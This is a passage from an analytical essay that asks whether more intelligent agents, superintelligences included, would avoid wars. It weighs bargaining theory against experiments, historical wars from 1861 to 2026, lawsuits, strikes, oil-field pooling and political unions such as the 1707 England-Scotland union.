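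It is also unclear how more intelligent people would play Quek's game without enforcement. A more intelligent B should see sooner that A can raise its demand. But Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one player could send money to another in the hope of getting some back. People with higher intelligence scores sent more, which took them further from the prediction for selfish players. They also returned more to partners who had sent a lot and less to those who had sent little. Intelligent people may therefore be more willing to risk trusting others than a theory of selfish players predicts.

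Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing partners' intelligence scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. They also tested a game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Higher scorers tried to force their preferred outcome when the two outcomes were not very unequal, which reduced coordination, but they gave way when the outcomes were more unequal. An agent that knows it is smarter than its rival may therefore be harder to make peace with than an equal.

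### Overconfidence

Greater intelligence seems more likely to remove overconfidence than any other cause of war. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) summarises their 2006 study of a computer wargame in which people played political leaders in a dispute. The men overestimated their chances of success, but the women did not. More overconfident players were more likely to attack.

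The researchers acknowledge that people in a competitive wargame may attack to win the game, not because they think war is good policy. In the 2012 study they therefore gave 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, three invented crises: a hijacked airliner, a resurgence of the Taliban and a possible coup in Latin America. Acting as the American president, each man chose to concede, negotiate or attack, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. More confident men chose more aggressive policies, and so did more conservative men.

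The second study is weaker evidence about mistakes than the first. The crises had no right answers, so the study measured confidence rather than overconfidence. The men also rated a policy they had already chosen, and someone who picks a military raid may think, perhaps correctly, that raids work better than talks.

The biases may have been useful. Johnson and colleagues cite an evolutionary model in which overconfident individuals can outcompete those who judge their chances accurately, for instance by bluffing an opponent. They suggest that overconfidence does more harm in modern war, where leaders are far from the battlefield. An agent that could bluff without fooling itself would not need the false belief.

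### From students to superintelligences

Each point in *Rationalist Experiments on War* was worth half a dollar, and only nine of the 17 rounds counted towards a player's pay. A war therefore cost a pair of players at most two dollars. Quek argues that low stakes may make the commitment problem look less serious than it is, since people whose lives depended on a promise would probably be less trusting. That is plausible for the games without enforcement, but when agreements are enforced, higher stakes might make people more careful and less willing to accept losses for the sake of fairness, which would make war less likely.

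He also points out that the theory applies to any decision-maker, not only national leaders. Experiments with ordinary players can therefore test whether the mechanism works at all, but there is no reason to expect presidents to fight at the same rates. This is partly why he compares the results with Japan's decisions before the Pacific War.

The simple rules are a bigger problem for learning about superintelligences. Quek's players could not talk, find a guarantor, hand over some of A's future strength or divide the shift into smaller steps. The computer either enforced the deal or it didn't. The LessWrong commenter expected superintelligences to invent a way of binding themselves, but no player in these games could try this. So the experiments can show how much an enforceable promise helps, but not whether smarter agents could make one.

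The higher and lower scorers in Proto and colleagues' sessions were all university students, and the usual participants had not studied economics or game theory. The difference in intelligence between the two groups is tiny compared with the difference between any of these students and a superintelligence. But the higher scorers already cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, so even a perfect reasoner could not do much better in that game.

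## Case studies and statistics of wars

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what each player could see and what a better choice would have earned. Historians have to work both out from the records, and they already know how the war ended, so a government that lost a reasonable gamble can look as foolish as one that ignored the evidence it had.

To show that a war was stupid, one has to show that a better reasoner with the same evidence and aims would have chosen differently. A bad result or waste is not enough, because both sides can end up worse off from a war even if neither reasoned badly.

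### The case for folly

In *The March of Folly* (1984), the historian Barbara Tuchman made the best-known case that governments blunder into disaster. She calls a policy folly if it harmed the government's own interests, people at the time could see this, and a workable alternative existed. One of her cases is Britain's loss of its American colonies. The taxes British governments tried to collect from the colonists were far smaller than the cost of the war that followed, and Edmund Burke, among others, warned Parliament against taxing them.

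The taxes fit her definition well, but the war fits it less clearly. By 1775 the dispute was about whether Parliament had any authority over the colonies, and ministers feared that each concession would lead to another demand. The colonists had reason to distrust Parliament too, because it had repealed one hated tax in 1766 and imposed new duties a year later, and no Parliament could bind the next. A wiser ministry might have avoided the quarrel, but once it had begun, even that ministry would have struggled to make a promise the colonists could believe. Burke's warnings don't settle the matter either, because almost every policy has critics. One would have to show that he had better reasons than the ministers and was not just lucky.

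The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that leaders who mean no harm tend to assume that others know this, and so mistake a frightened response for aggression. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders sent troops through North Korea towards the Chinese border, confident that China had no reason to feel threatened. China attacked and drove them back.

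This is good evidence of a bias, because the Americans had little reason to think that Mao's government saw them as they saw themselves. But it was also hard to tell what China would do. China had warned through an Indian diplomat that it would fight if American troops entered North Korea, but it might have said the same if it was bluffing. It then moved its army into Korea in secret, which gave it the advantage of surprise and hid the best evidence that the warning was sincere. Better reasoners would have taken the risk more seriously, but they still wouldn't have known whether China would fight.

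Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) separates errors about what other states can do from errors about what they intend. Germany's hope in 1914 that Britain would stay neutral looks like an error about intentions, but for most of the crisis the Germans had no British decision to misjudge, because the cabinet did not agree on what to do until the first days of August. Until then, even a perfect forecaster could only have given them the odds that Britain would fight. Fearon remarks that Levy's later review of research on the causes of war links such errors mainly to psychological biases and never discusses the reasons states have to mislead each other. A bias and a well-kept secret can lead to the same wrong forecast, so the forecast alone doesn't show which caused it.

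### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States, which had many times its industrial output, is often cited as an example of a stupid war. In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, a step towards the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia. The United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off the source of about 80% of its oil and left it with stocks for perhaps two years. Most of Japan's leaders had not expected such a severe response, so the move into Indochina was at least partly a miscalculation.

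After the embargo, Japan's leaders reasoned much like the declining side in the two-pie example. Naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944, and every month of waiting used up oil. At a series of conferences that autumn, the navy's chief of staff argued that if Japan had to fight, it should fight while it still could. The alternative was to accept American terms, which included withdrawing from China. That would have left Japan dependent on American oil, and nothing would have stopped the United States from cutting it off again to win the next dispute.

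So there was a real commitment problem, but it justified war only if Japan had a reasonable chance of gaining something by fighting. Japanese leaders did not expect to conquer the United States. They hoped that it would tire of fighting and let them keep their gains, which is why Fearon lists the case as a miscalculation of American willingness to fight a long war. They also had a better forecast. In August 1941 a group of young officials and officers at the government's Total War Research Institute simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo Hideki, then the army minister, replied that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia either.

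If the cabinet had believed the simulation, war would have looked far worse, and the American terms less bad by comparison. Greater intelligence would therefore probably have helped, even though Japan was right that its position was weakening. The army might still have refused to leave China, but it would have had to argue for a war it expected to lose.

### Britain and Germany in 1938–39

In the case of Britain and Hitler, learning more made war more likely. Soon after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that absorbing Austria and the Germans of Czechoslovakia "may only be the first step in a German expansion eastwards", though he added that this wasn't necessarily so. Powell describes the British and French concessions of those years as a way of finding out how much Hitler wanted. If his aims were limited, he would stop once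 he had achieved them. Otherwise he would ask for more.

In March 1939 Hitler occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia, and the British grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

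Powell concludes that Britain and Germany would have fought even if each had known everything the other knew. This may be partly because concessions such as Czechoslovakia strengthened Germany in the next round of bargaining, so Hitler could not credibly promise to stop making demands.

Another reading gives hidden information a larger role. Hitler had seen Britain back down over Czechoslovakia and had some reason to expect the same over Poland. Powell accepts that this could explain the events of 1939. He finds it much harder to explain why Germany planned to invade Britain in the summer of 1940, when the British had already shown that they would fight.

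If British leaders had understood Hitler better in 1938, they would probably have stopped making concessions sooner. That might have made the war less destructive, but it would not obviously have prevented it. A better forecast in Berlin would have been more likely to prevent the war, since Hitler lost everything by it, unless he was the compulsive gambler that Fearon suspects.

### Iraq in 2003

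The United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Even so, *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that rational leaders could have chosen this war. A nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam Hussein from any outside attempt to overthrow him, and American leaders expected an invasion to be easy, as their 1991 victory had been. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also made them doubt that they would detect threats in time and fear that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists.

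Suppose an invasion would cause a loss of 10 and certainly remove the threat, while an undetected nuclear programme would cause a loss of 200. Invading is then worthwhile if the chance of such a programme is above 5%. If leaders come to think the programme would cause a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 1%. Debs and Monteiro see the Iraq War as an application of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Cheney, which called for treating some unlikely dangers as certain.

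In their model, a state decides whether to arm, and its new weapons take time to arrive. If its rival could always see it arming, there would be no war, however large the power shift, because the threat of an immediate attack would deter the state from starting. War becomes possible when the work might go unnoticed. Iraq couldn't bind itself not to arm in secret, and it is hard to prove that a weapons programme doesn't exist. The model may also explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. Even before North Korea had a bomb, it could have done enormous damage with conventional weapons, and the United States had few options against it.

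A critique in Washington Monthly questions how a strike on a few nuclear facilities could cost too much if invading Iraq and occupying it for nearly a decade did not. It adds that the theory doesn't explain why the plan from the start was to occupy Iraq and make it a democracy.

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agrees that the commitment problem was real but thinks both governments deluded themselves. In his reply to Debs and Monteiro, he asks why Saddam kept his activities obscure when, by late 2002, he had every reason to prove that he had no weapons. Lake answers that Saddam also wanted to deter Iran and Iraq's Shia majority, who might have been bolder if they knew he was weak. He adds that nearly everyone in the American administration was convinced that the weapons programmes existed, so uncertainty did not drive them to war. They also failed to count the cost of governing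 Iraq afterwards. Lake considers "simple stupidity" as an explanation but suspects that the omission was deliberate, because a realistic estimate would have lost the war public support.

Debs and Monteiro answer that American officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out and weren't sure they would notice in time if it began. They think the misperceptions were real but the war could have happened without them. The war had broad support, and people still argue about whether Al Gore would have invaded as president.

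Saddam's secrecy need not have been foolish. Any proof that satisfied Washington would probably have reached Tehran as well, so he could not reassure one enemy and still frighten the other. A more intelligent leader would have faced the same dilemma, though a way to show the evidence to Washington alone might have removed it.

Leaders' neglect of the occupation's cost is a bigger problem for the rational explanation, because in Debs and Monteiro's own model the decision to invade depends on the cost of the war. In the example above, raising the cost from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 5% to 50%, or from 1% to 10% with the larger fear. A good forecast might therefore have prevented the invasion. But if Lake is right that leaders preferred not to have one, a better forecaster would not have helped, because the problem was what the leaders wanted.

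### Iran in 2026

Debs and Monteiro applied the same reasoning to Iran in 2013 and concluded that a preventive war would be a mistake. Iran had buried some of its nuclear facilities deep underground and built others near cities, so even a limited strike would have serious drawbacks. A strike probably wouldn't end the programme and might speed it up. They also thought that an Iranian bomb would change little, since the United States already had few options against Iran, and both the United States and Israel had strong nuclear deterrents.

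Israel and the United States nevertheless bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Conditions had changed in two ways that make preventive war more likely in the model. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences, which reduced the losses Israel could expect from an attack. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so other governments knew less about what remained of its nuclear programme. A second war within nine months also fits the warning that a limited strike would not settle the conflict.

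Such a fit is easy to find after the event, though, and the leaders' political interests or plain misjudgement could also explain the war. To choose between these explanations, historians would need to know what each government believed about the other's plans, and most records of this may stay secret for decades. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, point out that the hidden information that makes wars hard for states to avoid also makes them hard for scholars to predict. Outside observers usually can't get information that a government has hidden from its rivals.

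### The price of avoiding the American Civil War

Economists have estimated the price of one deal that might have prevented the American Civil War. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, calculated that buying the freedom of every enslaved person in the country at market prices in 1860 would have cost the federal government $2.7 billion. Goldin and Lewis (1975), in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*, estimated the cost of the war in two ways. Their direct measure adds up war spending, destroyed property and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded. Their indirect measure compares what people consumed over the following decades with what they would have consumed if the economy had kept growing without a war.

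| Billions of 1860 dollars | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of the war | 3.4 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Lost consumption | 5.2 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Price of freeing everyone enslaved | – | – | 2.7 |

By these figures, the North could have paid the whole price and still been better off than it was after the war. White Southerners would have received the money and avoided their war losses, which were larger than the North's. The payment would also have transferred wealth from taxpayers to slaveholders instead of destroying it, as the war did.

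The estimates depend on some contestable choices. Under the assumptions least favourable to their conclusion, Goldin and Lewis put the North's loss at only $2.3 billion, slightly less than the price of the buyout. Up to $2 billion of the South's loss may reflect freed people choosing to work shorter hours, which did them little or no harm. The buyout would also have paid slaveholders for a wrong they had done to others.

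Compensating slaveholders for emancipation would have been hard but not impossible. Goldin calculated that financing it with thirty-year bonds would have required an annual tax of $7.25 for every white person in the country, about 5% of average income. If the South had paid nothing, the tax for each white person elsewhere would have been $9.66. The economic historian Roger Ransom notes that even with payments spread over 25 years, federal spending would have had to triple, and that even people who wanted to end slavery were unwilling to pay so much.

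Nobody had these estimates in 1861, and many people on both sides expected a short war, but the cost was soon plain. In his March 1862 *Letter to James A. McDougal*, published by Teaching American History, Abraham Lincoln calculated that 87 days of war spending would buy the freedom of all 432,622 people enslaved in four border states and the capital, at $400 each. Half a day's spending would be enough for Delaware. Delaware had fewer than 2,000 enslaved people, but its legislature would not approve the plan, according to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation*.

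In April 1862 the government did buy freedom for enslaved people in the District of Columbia, under a law that paid loyal owners an average of up to $300 for each person freed (Mitchell, *I Held George Washington's Horse*). This was less than half the prewar price, and Goldin thinks owners accepted it readily because they feared getting nothing later. Mitchell calls this the only compensated emancipation in American history, but *Compensated Emancipation in Maryland during the Civil War* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2025) describes how the War Department promised payment in the summer of 1863 to individual slaveholders in the border states who freed men to join the army.

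Before the war, slaveholders had much less reason to sell. Slave prices rose about 5% a year after inflation in the 1850s, and Ransom reports an estimate that about a quarter of white income in the future Confederate states came from slavery. Goldin also notes that if everyone had known what the war would cost, the South could have held out for far more than the market price. The two sides would then have disagreed over how to divide the savings from avoiding war.

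### Why no compromise held

Slaveholders also had to ask whether the North would keep any bargain it made. According to Weingast's *Institutions and Political Commitment* (2002), they had long relied on an informal rule that Congress should admit free and slave states in pairs. This gave each section half the Senate and therefore a veto over national laws. By the 1850s immigration had made the North much more populous, and there were no new slave states to restore the balance. Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, and he may have meant it, but he couldn't commit the next president to the same policy.

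Grossman (2003), in *and six hundred thousand men were dead*, asks why North and South, after seventy years of compromises, did not agree on a new constitutional guarantee for slavery. One proposal, the Crittenden Compromise of December 1860, would have permanently protected slavery in the existing slave states and in some western territories. Republicans rejected it because they opposed any expansion of slavery. Southerners doubted that such guarantees would last. They believed Britain had broken its 1833 assurances to West Indian slaveholders as soon as the planters lost their political power.

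Grossman models the dispute as a choice of policy on a scale from 0, unlimited rights for slaveholders, to 100, the strongest restrictions the North might want. A constitution limits how far the North can go after it wins an election. The limit holds only if the South prefers it to war and the North prefers respecting it to breaking it. Once the North has imposed a policy, the South may be unable to undo it fully, even by winning a war.

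For example, suppose the North would win a war 70% of the time. If the South fights at once and wins, it can set the policy to 0, but if it waits until the North breaks the limit, winning only returns the policy to 50. If war harms each side as much as a 10-point policy loss, the South will accept any limit up to 80. If the North breaks the limit and the South fights, the North can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 75, so it will respect any limit of at least 75. A constitution with a limit between 75 and 80 would therefore prevent war.

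If the issue matters twice as much to both sides, the damage from war amounts to only 5 points for each of them, relative to the stakes. The South will then accept only a limit of 75 or lower, and the North will respect only a limit of 80 or higher, so no constitution works. In Grossman's explanation of the war, the future of slavery had by 1861 become too important to both sides, relative to the expected damage from fighting, for any peaceful settlement to last.

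Peaceful secession would not have solved the problem either. An independent South would probably have tried to expand west and south, and it could have controlled the North's access to the sea along the Mississippi. Grossman cites the historian Robert Fogel's view that letting the South secede would only have postponed the war until the South had a better chance of winning.

Better foresight about the war's losses might have helped. If both sides expected to lose 5 points from war when the true loss was 10, accurate forecasts would have created a range of limits that could hold. Leaders who had known that 600,000 men would die might have found the Crittenden plan, or something like it, easier to accept. But peace on those terms would have left millions of people enslaved who had no part in the bargaining.

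Econlib's *Slavery, Compensation, and the Limits of Economics* doubts that any price would have persuaded slaveholders to give up slavery. It argues that they wanted power over other people, and cites the century of segregation and violence that white Southerners maintained after the war despite its economic cost. The sales in the District of Columbia show that some owners would accept payment, although they lived in the Union's capital and could see that slavery might soon end without it. If most Southern slaveholders valued domination for its own sake, greater intelligence would not have made them more willing to sell.

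### How often disputes become wars

Case studies give a distorted picture because historians write about the wars that happened. The Correlates of War project, a long-running database, has recorded more than 2,000 disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It counts about 95 wars between states up to 2007, so fewer than one dispute in twenty became a war. Lake and Wan add that researchers realised how rare war was only after they counted all the pairs of states that could have fought. Even states with serious conflicts of interest usually avoid war. Leaders of ordinary intelligence therefore find a peaceful outcome most of the time, or at least postpone the fight.

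Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), found that democracies won about 93% of the wars they started, while dictatorships won about 60%. A state can reasonably start a war it will probably lose if it expects peace to be even worse, so the dictatorships' losses don't prove bad judgement. A high rate of victory doesn't prove good judgement either, because a winner might have got nearly the same terms without fighting. The difference in win rates does suggest that democracies choose their wars with more care, perhaps because their leaders lose office if they fail.

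Some researchers have tested the bargaining explanations directly. Mutual optimism is hard to test because states try to hide what they believe and what their opponents don't know. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) got around this by using secret alliances that historians have since uncovered. A state with a secret ally has good reason to be more optimistic about a war than its opponent thinks it should be. They found that such optimism made conflict more likely. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015) tested the effect of power shifts by estimating how much each state's power was likely to change, and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely.

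These results support both explanations but can't show how many wars each accounts for. Secret alliances are only one kind of secret, and others may never come to light. States that see a dangerous shift coming may also negotiate to prevent it, and if they succeed, the data may show only a year without war.

Lake and Wan mention that democracies have rarely if ever fought one another, which also fits the information explanation. One explanation for this pattern is that open debate makes it easier for other states to judge what a democracy will do. If that is right, making states easier to predict has prevented some wars without making anyone more intelligent. But democracies differ from other states in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

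### How long wars last

Two sides that fight because they misjudge each other should learn from the fighting and then settle, so how long wars last is some evidence of why they continue. Powell compares the 123 civil wars mentioned earlier with 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985. The wars between states lasted about 15 months on average.

| | Wars between states | Civil wars |
|---|---|---|
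| Number of wars | 78 | 123 |
| Lasted at least five years | 6 (8%) | 70 (57%) |

Hidden information could plausibly explain many wars between states. A few months of battle can show which army is better, and most of these wars were short. Hidden information is a poor explanation for a civil war that lasts ten years, since by then the two sides know each other well.

The commitment problem better explains such wars. Rebels who make peace usually have to give up their weapons, and afterwards the government can break its promises at little risk. Both sides may keep fighting even though they know this and know roughly who is winning. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Barbara Walter found that civil wars were much more likely to end in a lasting settlement when an outside power guaranteed the rebels' safety while they disarmed.

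## Disputes that were settled by contract, joint venture or union

Two companies that settle a lawsuit can rely on a court to enforce the settlement, while a state that signs a treaty has to trust the other side to keep it. Lawsuits, strikes and business mergers therefore show how well people compromise when the commitment problem is small. They usually reach a compromise, but some negotiations fail even when both sides would gain a lot from an agreement.

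### Lawsuits

A lawsuit, like a war, has a bargaining range because both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning 100 at trial, and a trial costs each side 10. The plaintiff can expect to gain 40 from a trial and the defendant can expect to lose 60, so both would prefer any settlement between 40 and 60. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) cites an estimate that legal costs in asbestos suits were so high that only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs.

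Lawyers often say that 95% of civil cases settle. In *Settlement as Construct*, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) trace this figure to studies that counted every case without a trial as a settlement. They used machine learning to read American federal court records and found that the parties had resolved about 57% of cases, at least in part. The legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg presents figures for 1,672 employment discrimination cases, of which 58% settled, more than a third ended in a dismissal or a ruling against the plaintiff before trial, and only 6% went to trial. In the cases that ended in either a settlement or a trial, the parties chose to settle about nine times in ten.

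Economists explain the remaining trials much as political scientists explain wars. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo 2014) describes two main theories. In one, the sides disagree about what the court will do, and they go to trial if the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose, by at least their combined legal costs. In the other, the defendant has private information, such as how careless it was, and the plaintiff gambles on a high demand, much as A gambled on a low offer when it didn't know how much war would harm B. Courts reduce this problem by making each side hand over relevant documents before trial, but no one can make a state do that.

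Litigants who go to trial often end up worse off than if they had settled. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane compared the results of 2,054 California cases with the last offers each side had rejected. In 61% of cases the plaintiff got no more than the defendant had offered, and in 24% the defendant paid at least as much as the plaintiff had demanded. The paper calls these refusals decision errors, but a sensible gamble can also turn out badly. Plaintiffs who did no better than the offer fell short of it by only $43,100 on average, while others won very large awards. The averages for each group imply that, before legal fees, trials brought plaintiffs about $420,000 more than defendants had offered and cost defendants about $130,000 less than plaintiffs had demanded. So on average neither side would have gained by accepting the other's last offer, unless its fees exceeded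 those amounts. But they could have saved the fees by settling somewhere in between.

### Bias in lawsuits and strikes

Better evidence of bad reasoning comes from experiments in which both sides have the same information. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair played a plaintiff suing the other for $100,000. If they did not settle within 30 minutes, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, which turned out to be $30,560. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and the results counted towards the students' grades. Before negotiating, some pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own cases.

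| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Since nobody had private information about the case, the gap in the first group came from how the students read the evidence. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Landeo describes, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the case and predicting the award. They settled more often and more quickly than students who knew from the start.

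A few minutes of thinking about the other side's case removed nearly all the failures to settle, which strongly supports the claim that better reasoning would prevent some conflicts. But Babcock and colleagues found in earlier work that telling people about the bias made no difference, because they expected their opponents to be biased and thought they themselves were immune. Landeo adds that people generally remain biased even with experience.

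An agent might also have a reason to keep its bias. In a model by Farmer and Pecorino that Landeo discusses, overrating one's own case works like a commitment to refuse low offers. The other side has to offer more to someone who sincerely expects to win, though a trial also becomes more likely. A superintelligence that reasoned perfectly would have to give up this advantage or commit itself in another way.

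Unions and employers renew most contracts without a strike, but sometimes a strike lasts for weeks over terms they could have agreed on at the start. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people bargained in a laboratory where failure to agree led to a costly strike. The more each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured that side, the longer the strike lasted. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports the same bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides judged fair pay by looking at similar districts nearby, but the unions tended to choose districts that paid more.

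Correcting this bias would not prevent every strike. Loewenstein says in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair. A union and an employer with different standards of fairness could therefore clash even if neither was biased.

### Oil companies that would not pool

Companies that drill into the same oil reservoir have even more to gain from a deal. In the United States, several companies often hold leases above one reservoir, and the oil belongs to whoever pumps it out. Because oil flows underground, each company hurries to drain it before its neighbours do. They drill far more wells than they need and release the pressure that pushes the oil up, which leaves much of it trapped for good. They could avoid this by pooling their leases, so that one company runs the field and the others take fixed shares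 of the profit. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that early pooling would recover two to five times as much oil from some fields.

Yet Libecap and Wiggins, who compared three states with different rules in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (1985), found that private negotiations to pool usually failed. On the Slaughter field in west Texas, the companies ended up with 28 separate units and spent about $156 million on 427 wells just to stop oil from crossing the boundaries between units.

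| | Rule for pooling | Share of oil from fully pooled fields, 1948 | Share in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Mostly federal land, where companies can pool before anyone finds oil | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | From 1951, companies with 63% of the acreage can force the rest to join | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | Every company has to agree | 0% | 20% |

Their main explanation is private information. A company learns about its own part of the reservoir by drilling there, and other companies have little reason to trust what it tells them. Companies can also interpret shared data very differently. On the Prentice field, also in west Texas, their estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. The companies also can't correct a mistake in the shares later, because once the operator has moved the wells to suit the whole field, nobody can tell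 which lease the oil came from.

Suppose two companies with leases on the same field would earn 100 between them by racing and 150 by pooling. If each believes its own lease is good enough to earn it 80 in a race, no division of the 150 satisfies both. They would then race and lose a third of what the field could earn, even though a court would have enforced any contract they signed.

Before anyone has drilled, nobody has a private estimate to defend. Companies on federal land usually agreed within six months at that stage, and they divided the profits by acreage. On older federal fields, where drilling had come first, negotiations dragged on or collapsed as they did in Texas. This is good evidence that private estimates hinder agreement, since the landowner was the same and only the timing had changed. Agreement also became easier when a field was nearly empty and the estimates had converged,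 but by then the companies had lost most of what they could have gained.

Companies had reasons besides hidden information to refuse to pool, so a refusal was not necessarily a mistake. Texas regulators gave small companies generous drilling permits and, in the huge East Texas field, set quotas for each well. A single one-acre lot had 27 producing wells. Small companies knew they would lose this advantage if shares depended on acreage, so they opposed pooling agreements and blocked laws that would have forced them to join. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, add that pooling may not always raise the total gain, because the contracts can't cover everything that might happen. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, examine similar limits on fields that contain both oil and gas.

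### The European Coal and Steel Community

States that pool an industry have no higher court that can force them to keep the agreement. In 1950 France faced a power shift because West German industry was recovering and the Allies could not restrict it forever. France also wanted coal from the Ruhr for its steel mills. On 9 May the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

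France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in 1951 creating the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work the next year. The members abolished tariffs and quotas on coal and steel among themselves. Companies kept their mines and mills, but a nine-member High Authority could tax their output and fine them for breaking the rules, and a new court heard disputes. West Germany escaped some of the Allied restrictions and took part as an equal. France got access to German coal and could see what German steelmakers were doing, which would make it harder for those firms to supply a secret arms programme.

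The arrangement dealt with both main causes of war between rational states. It made a German build-up easier to see, and it made Germany's recovery less threatening by giving its neighbours a share in managing it. But it didn't make war physically impossible, because each government could still have seized the mills on its own territory. Even in peacetime, the governments had not given up control. When demand for coal fell in the late 1950s, they refused to approve the High Authority's emergency plan.

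France and Germany have been at peace ever since, but it is hard to know how much the Community contributed. Western powers occupied West Germany until 1955, American troops stayed afterwards, and both countries feared the Soviet Union more than each other. Britain stayed out of the Community until 1973 and had no war with Germany in those years either. The Community probably did more to make France accept Germany's recovery than to prevent a war. It also followed Germany's total defeat, so it is not an example of two undefeated rivals pooling their strength to avoid fighting.

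### England and Scotland

The union of 1707 went much further, because it replaced England and Scotland with a single state. The two had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. Queen Anne had no surviving children, and in 1704 the Scottish parliament claimed the right to choose a different successor from England's. England was at war with France and did not want a hostile king on its northern border. It threatened to treat Scots as foreigners and ban their main exports unless they accepted the English successor or began talks on a union.

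Scotland had its own reasons to agree. Scottish investors had just lost a large part of the country's savings in a failed colony at Darien, in Panama, and a union would open England's colonies to Scottish merchants.

England and Scotland could easily have disagreed about how many seats Scotland should have in the new House of Commons. Scotland had about a sixth of the combined population, which would have given it around 90 of the 558 seats, but it paid only about a fortieth of the taxes, which would have given it fewer than 15. They settled on 45 without having to agree on which standard was fair. Scotland kept its own law, courts and church.

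England also paid Scotland £398,085, officially because the Scots would now help repay England's debts. Much of the money went to people who had invested in Darien, and some of them sat in the parliament that voted on the treaty. The English government secretly sent another £20,000, mostly to pay overdue salaries to office-holders. Historians disagree about whether this money bought votes. Crowds rioted against the union, so the private interests of leaders may have led to a peaceful settlement that many of their people did not want.

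Once the Scottish parliament had abolished itself, it could not enforce the terms of the union. In 1712 the new parliament restored the right of landowners to appoint ministers in the Scottish church, which many Scots considered a breach of the treaty. A motion in the House of Lords to dissolve the union failed by four votes in 1713, and supporters of the exiled Stuart kings launched major rebellions in 1715 and 1745. The union survived, and England and Scotland have not fought each other as separate states since, although they might not have done so even if they had shared only a monarch.

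### Why unions of states are rare

In *Uniting States*, Parent (2011) calls voluntary unions "balancing coalitions of last resort". In his view, states give up their independence only when a shared enemy leaves them no safer way to defend themselves. The threat has to be severe, last a long time and affect both sides about equally. This explains why growing trade and communication have not led to more mergers, and why the number of states has kept rising.

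Parent tests the idea on the United States, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway, Gran Colombia, and Europe. These cases do not give much reason to expect peace within a union. Gran Colombia, which covered much of northern South America, fell apart around 1830, and Norway left Sweden in 1905. Switzerland had a short civil war in 1847, and the United States had a terrible one. Bunk's *A Shotgun Wedding*, a review of Eli Merritt's book on the American Revolution, describes jealousy and barely disguised hostility among the American states even while they fought Britain together.

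Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, objects that Parent left out relevant cases, such as the United Arab Republic, and argues that threats at home and the political interests of individual leaders can also produce a union. Egypt and Syria formed the United Arab Republic in February 1958. A month earlier, a group of Syrian officers had flown to Cairo to ask the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to unite the two countries. Syria's factions feared one another, and some worried about the growing strength of the communists. Nasser agreed on condition that Syria accept a full merger and dissolve its political parties.

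Egypt had about five times as many people as Syria, and Egyptians soon held much of the power. Syrian officers resented their Egyptian commanders, and businessmen resented Nasser for nationalising large companies. In September 1961 Syrian officers seized Damascus and declared independence. Nasser sent a small force but quickly called it off.

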